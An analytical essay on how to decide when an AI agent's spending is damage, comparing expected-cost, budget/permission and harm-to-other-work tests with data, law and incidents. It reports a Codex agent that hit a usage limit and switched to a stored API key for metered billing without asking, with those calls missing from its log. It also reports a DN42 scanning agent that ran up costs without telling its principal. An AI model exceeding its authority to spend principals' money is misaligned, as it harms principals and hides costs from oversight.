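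The categories leave some gaps. Taken literally, "monetary loss" could describe the cost of any paid run, and the label for wasteful execution depends on the word "excessive", which again has no threshold. That label also covers only tasks that the agent completes, so a search that never ends would have to go under another heading, such as flawed planning, even though it is clearly wasteful.

### What a test has to do

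Suppose four agents each spend $300 looking for the same fault in a program:

| What the agent did | Fault fixed? | Damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Worked through many plausible causes and found the right one | Yes | No |
| Worked through many plausible causes, found none that fitted and reported what it had ruled out | No | No |
| Repeated one failing command, with the same error every time | No | Yes |
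| Fixed the fault for $10, then spent $290 repeating checks that had already passed | Yes | Yes, about $290 |

These runs all spent the same amount, so the amount can't determine which of them count as damage. The result can't determine it either, because if we judged only by results, we would excuse the agent that kept repeating its checks and blame the one that searched sensibly and found nothing.

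The sensible failure is the harder of the two to accept, because the principal is $300 poorer and the fault is still there. But principals often have good reasons to pay for attempts that will probably fail. If a fix is worth $5,000 and an attempt has a one in five chance of finding it, the attempt is worth $1,000 on average, well above its $300 price. Ten such attempts cost $3,000 and should produce about two fixes, worth $10,000. If every failure counted as damage, the principal would have suffered damage about eight times while coming out $7,000 ahead. Whether spending counts as damage must therefore depend on what the agent knew, or could easily have found out, when it spent the money.

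It also has to apply to parts of a run separately. The first $10 of the last run in the table was well spent, and it would be wrong to classify the whole $300 as either damage or acceptable spending.

The size of the loss presumably matters too. Nobody wants a loop that wastes three cents before it stops, but calling that damage would make the word useless. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act handles small cases by setting a $5,000 minimum, which is too high to be useful for someone whose entire balance is $5. A sensible minimum would have to depend on how much the principal has to lose.

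It can be hard to tell whether a run is one "that nobody would have wanted." A principal who is waiting for a server to come back before a morning deadline might gladly pay for an agent to retry the same failing command every minute through the night, even though the repetition looks pointless. Whether it is damage depends on what this principal would have wanted, which the agent may have to infer from very little information.

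## Should the test be what the task was expected to cost?

Under the expected-cost test, spending is damage when it far exceeds what such a task normally costs. People usually notice overspending the same way, when a bill is much higher than they expected. The test is attractive because providers already record what each run costs, so nobody has to judge the quality of the agent's work. But people must define "normally" and "far exceeds" before they can apply it.

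### Stating the test exactly

Suppose comparable runs typically cost m and this run cost x. Under the test, the run did damage if x is greater than k × m, where k is a multiple fixed in advance. The damage is the amount above k × m, because anything below that is within the normal range.

The typical cost should be the median, which is the middle value when runs are ranked by cost. If nine runs cost $1 each and a tenth costs $91, the median is $1 but the average is $10. If later runs were compared with the average, that one runaway run would make the next one look much more normal.

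Runs are comparable only if they use the same model and settings on the same kind of task. In Smékal's experiments, raising the thinking effort from lowest to highest made a task cost 3.6 to 6.5 times as much.

Somebody also has to set m, the expected cost, before the run starts. If the agent could revise m during the run, m would rise with every extra dollar spent and no run could exceed it. A revised figure should count only if the principal has seen it and let the agent continue.

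Finally, m has to be the cost of the task the principal set, not of the method the agent chose. An agent might rent five large machines for a job that needs only a small one and forecast the rent perfectly, but the principal would still pay far too much.

### How much the cost of one task varies

The broadest measurements come from coding. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests that show whether a fix works. Each model tried each problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Newer models may spend differently.

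Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem, but on average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

Differences between problems were larger. The problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, and problems that used more tokens also varied more from one run to the next. Smékal's five tasks came from the same collection, and their median costs ranged from 11 cents to $1.16. So "fixing a bug" is too broad a category for the test, because normal spending on the most expensive of those five tasks is about ten times normal spending on the cheapest.

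Token use also depends on the model. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the 230 problems that every model solved.

Bai and colleagues also checked whether the extra spending improved results. They ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost and compared success rates. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. They claim in the introduction that accuracy falls at the highest costs, but their main results show a plateau. The more expensive runs also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file.

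This gives the test some support. If a run costs much more than other runs on the same problem, the extra spending probably isn't improving its chance of success, and the agent may well be repeating work without making progress. But the evidence is about averages. An agent may reopen a file because it has learned something that changes how the file should be read, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that repetition doesn't dominate every expensive run. Success levels off rather than collapsing as cost rises, so the most expensive run on a problem succeeds about as often as those in the middle. A rule that treated every such run as damage would include many that succeeded.

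Agents can also run up high bills on problems they can't solve. The eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems they all failed than on the problems they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues think the models probably can't reliably recognise when to give up.

### Who can say what a task should cost?

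The principal may underestimate what a task will cost, even though they are the obvious person to ask because it's their money. Most people's sense of what AI costs comes from chatting with it, and in Bai and colleagues' comparison, an agent's coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code.

Experts' time estimates are a limited guide to how many tokens an agent will use. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with the tokens that the agents used and found a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means that they agree completely. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Of those rated at over an hour, 11.1% took fewer tokens than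 the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

Agents don't forecast their own spending well either. Bai and colleagues told each agent to estimate the tokens it would need for a task. It could inspect the code and run the existing tests, but was told not to fix anything. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, so the forecasts accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. Forecasting also used tokens, less than half as many as the task itself for most models but more than twice as many for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.

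Every model's forecasts were too low, which is a serious problem for the test because a low forecast makes ordinary runs look excessive. The researchers thought a worked example in their instructions might have caused the bias, but when they removed it for two models, the forecasts got worse.

The remaining option is to measure the cost with a trial run. Smékal wrote twelve descriptions of each of the five tasks, including a full specification, the raw output of a failing test and an instruction that gave away the fix. The model attempted every description fifteen times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for 2,700 runs in all. Smékal then predicted what each task would cost under each description and effort level. Predictions based only on the other four tasks had a median error of 161%. Adding a single trial run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, reduced the median error to 36%.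 It also raised the correlation with the cost of individual runs from 0.08 to 0.72, well above what the agents in Bai and colleagues' study achieved by forecasting.

A trial run does the very work whose cost it is meant to forecast. Smékal's model nearly always succeeded on four of the five tasks, so the trial would usually have fixed the bug and left nothing to forecast. The method makes more sense for work that an agent repeats, such as a nightly check or a report on each new customer.

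The principal's wording also affects the cost. When Smékal cut the full specification down to a bare description of what the user wanted, spending rose by 29.7%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 5.1% to 58.7% and a 95% interval that just includes zero. Spending rose by 13% to 24% on four of the tasks and by 115% on the fifth. Apart from the instruction that gave away the fix, the raw test output was the cheapest description for four of the five tasks at the lowest effort, so untidiness doesn't seem to be the problem. Smékal's explanation is that agents do less work when they know exactly which cases have to pass.

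A fair expectation is therefore what the task normally costs when someone describes it as this principal did. Otherwise the agent would get the blame for an overrun caused by a vague instruction.

### Setting the multiple

Costs still vary between runs when nothing about the task changes. Smékal measured this variation as a geometric standard deviation, with a median of 1.34 across all settings. If costs are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of runs of a task that typically costs $1 will cost between 75 cents ($1 ÷ 1.34) and $1.34.

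A common convention treats results more than three standard deviations from the centre as abnormal. On this scale standard deviations multiply, so the threshold is

1.34 × 1.34 × 1.34 ≈ 2.4

times the typical cost. Only about one ordinary run in 740 would exceed it.

Bai and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. The highest of four draws from such a distribution is typically a little under twice the lowest, close to the factor of two they found across eight other models. A geometric standard deviation of 1.4 would match their figure better and put the threshold at about 2.7.

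The 30-fold gap doesn't fit a lognormal with a spread of 1.34, under which two runs of the same task would practically never differ that much, even in billions of attempts. So either some tasks vary far more than Smékal's did, or costs have a heavier tail than the lognormal, with more very expensive runs. Smékal's experiment could hardly have revealed such a tail, because it stopped every run at $4 or 120 turns. With a heavy tail, a threshold of 2.4 would catch many more than one ordinary run in 740. Some of the runs in the tail are presumably runaways, which the test ought to catch, but their cost alone doesn't distinguish them from runs that took many steps to reach a good answer.

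For a new task, the threshold has to allow for error in the forecast as well. Assume that forecast errors are also lognormal and are independent of the variation between runs. The multiple at three standard deviations is then

k = exp(3 × √(s² + f²))

where s is the natural logarithm of 1.34, or about 0.29, and f is the standard deviation of the forecast error on the same scale. Half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre, so a median error of e gives f = ln(1 + e) / 0.674. Putting in Smékal's errors gives:

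| Basis for the expectation | Median forecast error | Multiple (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Many earlier runs of the same task | Close to 0 | 2.4 |
| Ten trial runs | 25% | 3.8 |
| One trial run | 36% | 5.1 |
| Other tasks only | 161% | 78 |

These multiples are rough because they come from five tasks and one model. They also somewhat overstate the error in forecasts based on trial runs, because Smékal used trials at one setting to predict costs at others. But the last row shows that the test is of little use for an unfamiliar task. A principal who applied the multiple of 2.4 to such a task would constantly classify normal work as damage, while a threshold of 78 times the forecast would catch almost no damage.

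Using only a multiple also lets trivial losses count as damage. Smékal's cheapest task typically cost 11 cents, so its threshold would be 27 cents, and a run that cost 40 cents would count as damage of 13 cents. A company whose agents make 10,000 runs a day would get about 13 such cases daily from ordinary variation alone. So the excess should also have to be above a minimum dollar amount.

For expensive jobs, a multiple of the expected cost can be too generous. Spending on a job expected to cost $5,000 would have to pass $12,000 before it counted as damage, and most principals would want to hear about the overrun long before then.

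### The DN42 scan

The test works best when the gap between expected and actual cost is enormous, as it was in a case from May 2026 involving DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) describes how an agent acting for a user called JertLinc3522 asked the network's volunteers to register it so that it could build an index of the network. Lan Tian says such scans are fairly common, and the people who run them usually announce them, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

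The agent proposed a much bigger scan, covering a whole block of addresses every hour at 100 gigabits per second, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance and based mainly on Lan Tian's account. Many participants in the hobby network have connections a hundredth or a thousandth as fast. The agent rented five large machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to run the scan.

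No machines could have done this job, because the block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 10³⁶. One participant estimated that scanning a single subnet at that speed would take on the order of a thousand years, and the block contains about 72 quadrillion subnets of that size.

The principal stopped the agent within 24 hours, reported a bill of $6,531.30, and said AWS later reduced it to $1,894. The blog's author did not verify the bill.

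The principal had set no cap or billing alarm, and apparently nobody had estimated the price in advance. But almost any sensible estimate gives the same answer. Afterwards the principal proposed to try again with a small agent limited to 100 megabits per second, a thousandth of the original speed. Even if we generously allow $50 for such a scan, the first bill was about 130 times the expected cost and the reduced bill about 38 times. The test has to use what an informed person would have estimated for the task, because a test that required an actual estimate would have had nothing to compare this bill with.

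But the agent didn't run up the whole bill by itself. Lan Tian writes that participants in the network's chat channel reached "a silent consensus" to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources once they had decided that it meant harm. They had it calculate how long the scan would take and sent it to a web page of generated nonsense, which it recognised as random words. One section of Lan Tian's post is headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which refers to data leaving AWS's network, for which AWS charges.

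*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* doesn't break the bill down, but the participants could have added a lot to it. Spread over five machines and 24 hours, $6,531 comes to $54 per machine per hour, while machines of this size rent for a few dollars an hour. One participant spoke of 30 servers, but that would still mean $9 an hour for each. So most of the bill was probably for something other than rent, most likely outgoing traffic. It isn't clear how much of that traffic the participants provoked.

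That uncertainty affects the amount of damage more than whether the spending counts as damage. The agent rented five machines without being tricked into it, and at $3 an hour each, they cost $360 a day even if they do nothing. That is already about seven times the generous estimate.

The agent repeatedly told the volunteers to hurry because its machines were "standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". It should have told the principal, who seems to have found out from the charges on the card.

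### How contracts treat estimates

Contract law has rules for jobs that cost more than expected. One is section 2-306(1) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly all American states have adopted. It covers contracts in which a buyer agrees to purchase whatever quantity it needs. If the need arises in good faith, the buyer may ask for more than the estimate, but not for a quantity "unreasonably disproportionate" to that estimate. If the parties stated no estimate, the quantity is compared with normal or comparable earlier quantities.

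The rule uses the estimate that the parties agreed on or, if there is none, the record of similar cases. That way of deciding whose expectation counts would also suit agents. The section sets no multiple, so courts decide what is disproportionate in the circumstances. The analogy is limited because the rule mainly protects a seller from having to deliver too much, while the test is meant to protect the person who pays.

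Section 649 of the German Civil Code is closer to the agent's situation. It applies when a contractor has given a cost estimate without guaranteeing it, and finishing the work turns out to cost substantially more. The contractor must tell the customer without delay, a duty that American government contracts can also impose. The customer may then end the contract for that reason, and owes only for the work already done and for expenses not covered by that payment.

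Under the German rule, if a contractor finds rotten beams behind a wall and the repair will cost three times the estimate, the contractor does wrong only by saying nothing and sending the bill at the end.

### Hard tasks

That distinction helps answer the main objection to the expected-cost test, which is that it penalizes agents for hard tasks. Difficulty often becomes apparent only during the work, and an agent that keeps going may be doing just what the principal would want. In Smékal's experiment, an initial limit of 60 turns cut off 112 runs, disproportionately those with sparse descriptions. When Smékal reran them with a limit of 120 turns, 108 succeeded. The new attempts started from scratch, so some may have succeeded by taking a shorter route. Still, most of the runs that had looked excessive were evidently attempts at tasks the model could do.

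Very large bills can also be acceptable. The blog that reported the DN42 case also mentions Scott Chacon, who spent $15,000 and 45 billion tokens on rewriting Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to code. That is more than twice the DN42 bill, but he had set a budget, read the bill and decided the result was worth it.

The objection would be strong if crossing the threshold proved damage, but it is much weaker if the agent only has to notify the principal, as under the German rule. The agent would report what it had spent, what it had found and what it now expected the task to cost, and the principal would decide whether to continue. A false alarm would interrupt the task rather than end it before it was finished. The principal could therefore set the threshold at a low multiple, such as 2.4, even for a fairly new task. What the principal spends after agreeing to a new estimate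 isn't an overrun, because the expectation has changed.

Giving notice when spending reaches a threshold doesn't help with waste that stays below it. In Bai and colleagues' study, about half of the more expensive models' file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file, even on problems that every model solved. Because this repetition was part of those models' normal cost, a principal who compares such a model only with its own past runs will see nothing unusual.

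## Should the test be what the principal budgeted or permitted?

The budget test compares spending with what the principal budgeted or permitted, so it doesn't require a record of comparable runs. It also treats hard tasks fairly, because the principal decides what a task is worth. But "budget" can mean at least four things, and an agent can exceed any one of them while staying within the others.

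### Four meanings of "budget"

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The developer has $500 of prepaid credits, has set a cap of $200 with the model provider and has told the agent to spend no more than $20. The developer has also agreed to pay for this repair and for nothing else. Small changes to the example let the agent exceed just one of the four:

| Meaning | In the example | How the agent could exceed only this one |
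|---|---|---|
| Money available | $500 in credits | The balance has dropped to $5, and the repair costs $12 |
| Technical cap | $200 | The developer has lowered the cap to $10, but it acts late and the repair costs $12 |
| Stated limit | $20 | The developer later writes "do whatever it takes", and the repair costs $25 |
| Permission | This repair only | The agent fixes the bug for $3, then spends $4 redesigning a page |

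An agent can also stay within only one of these limits. If the cap takes effect too late to stop it from spending $250 on redesigning pages, the spending is within the balance but exceeds every other limit. If the balance is $5, the cap is $10 and the developer has waived the stated limit, a $25 repair is permitted but exceeds both the balance and the cap.

An agent is permitted to spend what the principal wants it to spend. The account balance, the spending cap and any stated limit are evidence of what the principal wants, and some of that evidence is weak. A $500 balance is almost no guide to what one repair is worth to the developer. People tend to set caps at an amount that would be disastrous to spend, well above a sensible price for any single task. A stated limit is much better evidence, but it can go out of date, and it helps only if the agent can track its own spending. Researchers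 have tested this ability by giving agents explicit budgets.

### The Codex case

In July 2026 an agent apparently broke none of its instructions but still spent money its principal had not agreed to spend. The principal, a user called dev112, described the incident on OpenAI's developer forum in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026).

The user had divided a large batch of images and videos among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, all running on a ChatGPT subscription. Each session had instructions to keep working until its share was complete and a list of things it must not do. The list ruled out ChatGPT's website but didn't mention OpenAI's API, where use is metered. The user had no plans to use the API, so they didn't think to forbid it.

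When one session reached the subscription's usage limit, an on-screen message gave the options of buying more credits or waiting until 25 July. By the user's account, the session instead wrote programs that continued the work on metered billing, using a key that was stored elsewhere in the same project and that the user's own application needed. On 19 July, these programs made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453. Three automatic top-ups charged the user's card $329.25 in total. Google also billed the user, since the programs could also call its models, but the user couldn't separate the agent's share of that bill from the application's normal use.

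The user found out from the billing page. Codex's own log showed none of the metered calls, because separate programs had made them.

The post is one person's account, though it is unusually well documented for a complaint about a bill, with a usage export, invoices and excerpts from the session's transcript. OpenAI staff closed the discussion by saying they were reviewing the issue, without publishing a finding. The order of events is also uncertain. The code of the first program comes from the opening lines of the transcript, and the usage-limit message comes from its last lines, more than 4,000 lines later. If the transcript runs in order, the session had switched to metered billing before that message appeared, and the description of an agent that hit a limit and worked around it would need some revision. The agent would have had one less warning, although the spending would be no more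 authorised.

Nothing in the post suggests that the work was useless. The user calls it "competent pursuit of the goal I had given it" but objects, "I don't mind an agent spending money; I mind it deciding to."

### Limits that only send a warning

The user had set a spending limit of $600 a month for the organisation, with alerts at 80% and 100%. Spending in July came to $812.47. Without the $453 day, it would have been about $360, well under the limit. The user says the limit worked only as a notification, but doesn't claim that it malfunctioned.

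Even a limit that does stop spending can be slow to act. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* explains that billing data at Amazon Web Services (AWS) can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS's budgeting tool relies on this data, so it acts only after the money has been spent.

The size of the possible overrun follows from the delay. If a limit of L dollars relies on data that is d hours old, and an agent spends r dollars an hour, total spending can reach

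L + r × d

before the limit takes effect. A delay of 24 hours adds only $48 for a forgotten machine at $2 an hour, but $12,000 for an agent that spends $500 an hour. The same limit can therefore work tolerably for people and badly for agents.

InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was then charged $14,000 for a single day. Thieves had used its stolen access keys to run Claude models. No agent overspent, but the billing system can't distinguish a thief's calls from an agent's. The agency had expected its application to cost under $100, but a $100 budget checked against day-old figures might not have stopped any of the $14,000 in charges.

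In the DN42 case, AWS's budget alerts might have reached the operator only slightly sooner than the card charge did. An alert on the start of a rented machine is faster, because AWS records that event within minutes, long before the cost shows up, which gives the principal time to react. A rule that forbids large machines altogether works without the principal having to react.

This makes the technical cap a weaker measure of damage. In the Codex case the cap was $600, and the month's spending exceeded it by $212, so a test based on the cap would put the damage at $212. But the user had agreed to none of the $453. If the agent had done the same thing in a month with little other spending, the total would have stayed under the cap and the damage under this test would have been zero.

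### Access and permission

Another forum member gave a diagnosis that the user preferred to their own: "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost." A credential, such as a password or key, proves that its holder may use a system. The software made no distinction between the agent being able to spend the money and being allowed to.

Some commenters were less sympathetic. One called the incident a user error and compared the key to an unprotected treasure chest. The user accepted responsibility for the setup and for wrongly assuming that Codex would stop before spending money. They had assumed this because Claude Code, the agent they had used for years, always had.

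Leaving a key within an agent's reach may well be careless, and that matters when people argue about who should bear the loss. But it doesn't mean the user wanted the spending, just as a householder who carelessly leaves the back door open hasn't invited anyone in.

Another complaint is that the user had never forbidden metered billing. They had written a list of prohibitions, and a reader could reasonably infer that anything not on it was allowed. The instruction to keep working until the batch was complete also supports that reading. Agents are also useful partly because they find ways around obstacles. One commenter had seen an agent try several methods of connecting to GitHub until one worked, which is what most developers would want. The user agreed, but noted that none of those methods cost money.

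Still, if silence counted as consent, a principal would have to list every paid service an agent might find, including ones the principal has never heard of. In this case, the user had chosen a subscription, which has a fixed price. The limit message presented extra spending as the user's decision, and the key belonged to an application with its own purpose. None of these facts is conclusive, but together they make it hard to believe that the user would have agreed without at least asking the price.

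### Actual authority in agency law

Courts have long dealt with the same problem in human agents. The standard American summary of their rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is not binding on its own but which judges often follow. Its central concept is actual authority. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes it to act as it does (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

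Section 2.02 extends this beyond explicit instructions. An agent may also do what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law school text, gives the example of someone driving a package across the country, who may buy petrol on the principal's behalf without being told to. In the same text, repairing a car's brakes is acceptable, but opening a research laboratory to develop better ones is not. A comment on the section explains that someone who wants a thing done presumably also wants the steps it takes. A federal appeals court cited that comment in a case described in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018).

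If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the instruction in context.

The Codex case then depends on whether metered billing was more like the petrol or the laboratory. It resembles the petrol in that the work couldn't continue without some source of computation. But the driver has no free alternative, whereas the agent could have waited until 25 July, and the post mentions no deadline. Asking first would also have done no harm. I suspect a human assistant who used the application's key without saying anything would struggle to show actual authority, though the instruction to keep going makes the case closer than the user's account suggests.

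Section 8.09 helps answer the objection that the user never forbade the spending. It gives an agent two separate duties, to act only within its actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. The Codex session seems to have followed the user's instructions but probably exceeded its authority, which depends on what the principal wanted even when the principal didn't think to rule something out.

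An agent's authority can also end before its budget runs out. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would no longer agree. An agent with permission to search for a document doesn't keep that permission through a thousand identical searches. Section 3.15 also bears on agents that start other agents, because it lets an agent appoint a subagent only if it has the authority to do so.

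These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, since the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. The analogy is easier to draw because the standard is largely objective. One can ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the same instructions and messages without deciding whether a language model believes anything.

### Who bears an unauthorised expense

Section 8.14 of the Restatement, which the Mississippi Supreme Court quoted in *General American Life Insurance Company v. Stephen McCraw*, covers an agent's own spending. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a principal must reimburse an agent for a payment within the agent's actual authority. The principal must also reimburse an unauthorised payment that benefited it, unless the agent acted officiously, which roughly means meddling without good reason. The principal must cover the agent's other losses if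 that is fair in light of their relationship. The agent normally bears the cost of an unauthorised payment that does not benefit the principal.

That arrangement protects a principal whose human agent pays first and asks for the money afterwards. When an AI agent spends, the provider charges the principal's card directly, so the principal bears the loss from the start and can recover it only by persuading a company to refund the money.

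Under section 2.03, an agent can also bind its principal through apparent authority, when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has permission and that belief traces back to the principal's words or conduct. A provider that receives a request with a valid key can argue that it had good reason to believe the account holder approved. The principal might therefore owe the provider for the usage even if the agent wasn't allowed to use the key. This argument is weaker in the Codex case, because OpenAI built the agent as well as selling the tokens. Even so, OpenAI's support staff cited the terms of use and closed the user's first request without compensation, and Google gave the same answer about its share.

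The rule on beneficial payments suggests refining the budget test. An agent that exceeds its permission has done something wrong, but the damage may be less than the full amount it spent. If the user needed the finished image analysis and would have paid $100 to have it six days early, the damage is closer to $353 than to $453. The principal, not the agent, should decide what the benefit is worth, because otherwise an agent could justify any purchase by pointing to what it had bought.

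### What developers tell their models about spending

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, comes close to the law of actual authority and is in some respects stricter. It requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" for complex tasks. The scope covers which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects (including time and money spent) are acceptable, and when the model must stop for approval. OpenAI suggests recording the scope with a field for the maximum cost. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 and waits for confirmation before booking.

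The model must stay within the scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, it should tell the user and ask. Every scope must also include a time after which the model stops until someone approves a new one. Unless the instructions explicitly allow it, the model may not acquire resources or start sub-agents, and any sub-agents must operate under the same scope. Neither developers nor users can override these root-level rules.

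The same document lists direct purchases among the side effects that a model should minimise, and adds that "even simply generating tokens may technically consume the user's time and money". The word "technically" suggests that OpenAI regarded this as a minor point. The document also forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or to accumulate computing power as an end in itself. This is relevant to a suspicion the Codex user mentioned and then dismissed, that continuing on metered billing might be good for business.

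Under these rules, the Codex agent should have stopped and asked. This is arguable, because the user and the agent had never agreed on a maximum cost. But the subscription had run out and a message offered the user a choice, which looks like a clear case of a task that the agent couldn't complete within its existing scope. The case shows that a principal can't rely on the rules as a cap, but it doesn't show that they are badly written, because OpenAI states that its production models don't yet fully follow the document.

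Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement. It tells Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to respect standards that a user hasn't stated and might not mention even when asked about their goals. For example, a user may not want Claude to switch to a different programming language. A preference against switching to a different way of paying seems to be of the same kind. The constitution tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so an agent that stopped to ask about every small expense would be failing by being unhelpful.

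OpenAI's approach makes it easier to check afterwards whether an agent overspent, because someone can compare the bill with a recorded maximum. Anthropic's approach works better when the principal never thought about cost, which is probably true of most people who start a run. Both approaches give permission more weight than the money available, but neither gives a rule for an agent that has permission to spend but spends badly.

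### Pointless spending within the budget

Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jenkins had set up a token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Many of his staff need approval to exceed their spending limits, but Jenkins has no limit.

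The headline overstates the waste. Jenkins says that "some of that money is just wasted", partly because of the agent's mistakes and partly because he kept encouraging it until the project had drifted somewhere he didn't want to go. The budget test doesn't detect that waste, however large it was. The wallet refilled automatically, there was no cap or stated limit, and he was directing the work himself, so the agent exceeded none of the four budgets.

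Someone defending the budget test could reply that Jenkins had given permission for useful work and not for mistakes. That is probably true, and section 3.09 supports the idea that permission has implied limits. But applying this reply requires working out which part of the $1,000 was pointless, which is what the progress test is for. If permission means whatever the principal would have wanted on reflection, the budget test can never be wrong, but it no longer helps anyone decide a case. It is more useful if permission covers only what the principal said and what a reasonable agent would infer from it about money.

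Limits can still reduce this kind of waste by making the principal decide more often. If the wallet had refilled in steps of $100 and waited for Jenkins's approval each time, he would have had about ten chances to notice where the project was going. The Codex user wanted something similar, an approval that lets a task spend up to a fixed amount. They thought people would soon click a plain confirmation button without reading it.

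### Wanted spending beyond the budget

Uber is the best-known company to have spent its AI budget early, though reports differ on the details. The Information's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (2026), which broke the story, says the full year's AI budget was gone "just a few months into 2026". Mint says it was gone in four months. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) says it was the IT budget, and that it was gone in the first quarter.

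Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". This budget was a forecast of what Uber would need, and it was wrong because the company had encouraged its engineers to use AI tools as much as possible, with leaderboards ranking those who used them most. The spending exceeded the budget, but Uber had authorised it about as clearly as a company can.

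Uber's reaction supports that reading. According to Axios, its total AI spending has stayed stable since April, while weekly requests to agents have grown to 9.4 times their February level. If the budget lasted four months and spending then stayed at or above its average for those months, the full year would cost at least three times the original budget. These figures may not all cover the same set of tools, so the multiple is rough. But if Uber had regarded the overrun as damage, it would presumably have tried to bring spending back down to the plan.

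Instead, Uber tried to get more for its money. It sends simple tasks to cheaper models, limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens and shows engineers the running cost of a session. The cost per session fell by 52% from its peak in June. In *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Naga as saying costs fell "not because we've restricted access". That is slightly overstated, since Mint reports that Uber limited employees to $1,500 a month for each coding tool.

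Uber wanted the spending, but that doesn't prove it was worth the money. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, as saying that the link between the use of Claude Code and useful new features for customers "is not there yet." A principal can authorise spending and later regret it, and the budget test doesn't account for that regret.

An annual budget is also a poor standard for judging a single run. If a company budgets $1 million for the year and each run costs a dollar, the first million runs are within budget and the next one isn't, though it may be the most useful of all. The agent doing that run can't know that it exceeds the budget unless someone gives it access to the company's accounts, so the overrun is the responsibility of whoever planned the year's spending.

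A much larger figure has circulated since May. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reported that a company had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to put usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. Axios gives the claim one sentence, based on an unnamed consultant's account of an unnamed client. Lichtenberg later attributed the spending to Amazon without saying how he knew. At the $7,450 per employee that Ramp gave for the heaviest-spending 1% of firms in June, it would take about 67,000 employees to spend $500 million in a month. A very large company could have spent that much, but the figure is too weakly sourced to support an argument.

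If the story is true, the budget test has very little to compare the spending with. The company neither stated a limit nor set a cap, although Anthropic lets administrators set limits for individual users and for the whole organisation (ProPakistani, 2026). Employees who receive a licence with no limit can reasonably believe that their employer wants them to use it. That belief doesn't justify every use, and one technology chief complained to Axios that staff were using AI models to check the weather. But most of the $500 million would have been permitted spending, even if the total horrified the company.

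## Should the test be harm to other work?

An agent that spends no more than its principal permits can still halt a colleague's work if both draw on the same account. The other-work test counts this as damage because it compares what other people and programs did with what they could have done if the run had not taken the resource. Even a very large bill isn't damage by this test if nobody else needed the credits.

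Only work that needed the same resource counts as other work. A dollar spent on tokens could always have bought something else, so if every alternative purchase counted, all spending would be damage.

### How long other work has to wait

A rate limit refills within minutes, so an agent that uses all of it usually delays other work without preventing it. But the delay can continue after the agent has finished. The organisation in Anthropic's example may use 40,000 input tokens a minute. If its other programs need 20,000 a minute and one agent takes the whole limit for ten minutes, they fall 200,000 tokens behind. They then have 20,000 a minute to spare, so they catch up in another ten minutes. If the other programs need 36,000 a minute, they fall 360,000 behind and have only 4,000 a minute to spare, so catching up takes an hour and a half.

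In general, if other work needs n tokens a minute out of a limit of L, and an agent takes everything for t minutes, catching up takes a further

t × n / (L − n)

minutes. A burst that hardly matters in a quiet organisation can therefore disrupt a busy one for hours. The formula assumes that delayed requests simply wait. A customer who gets no reply from a support program for ten minutes may give up, and then the work is lost.

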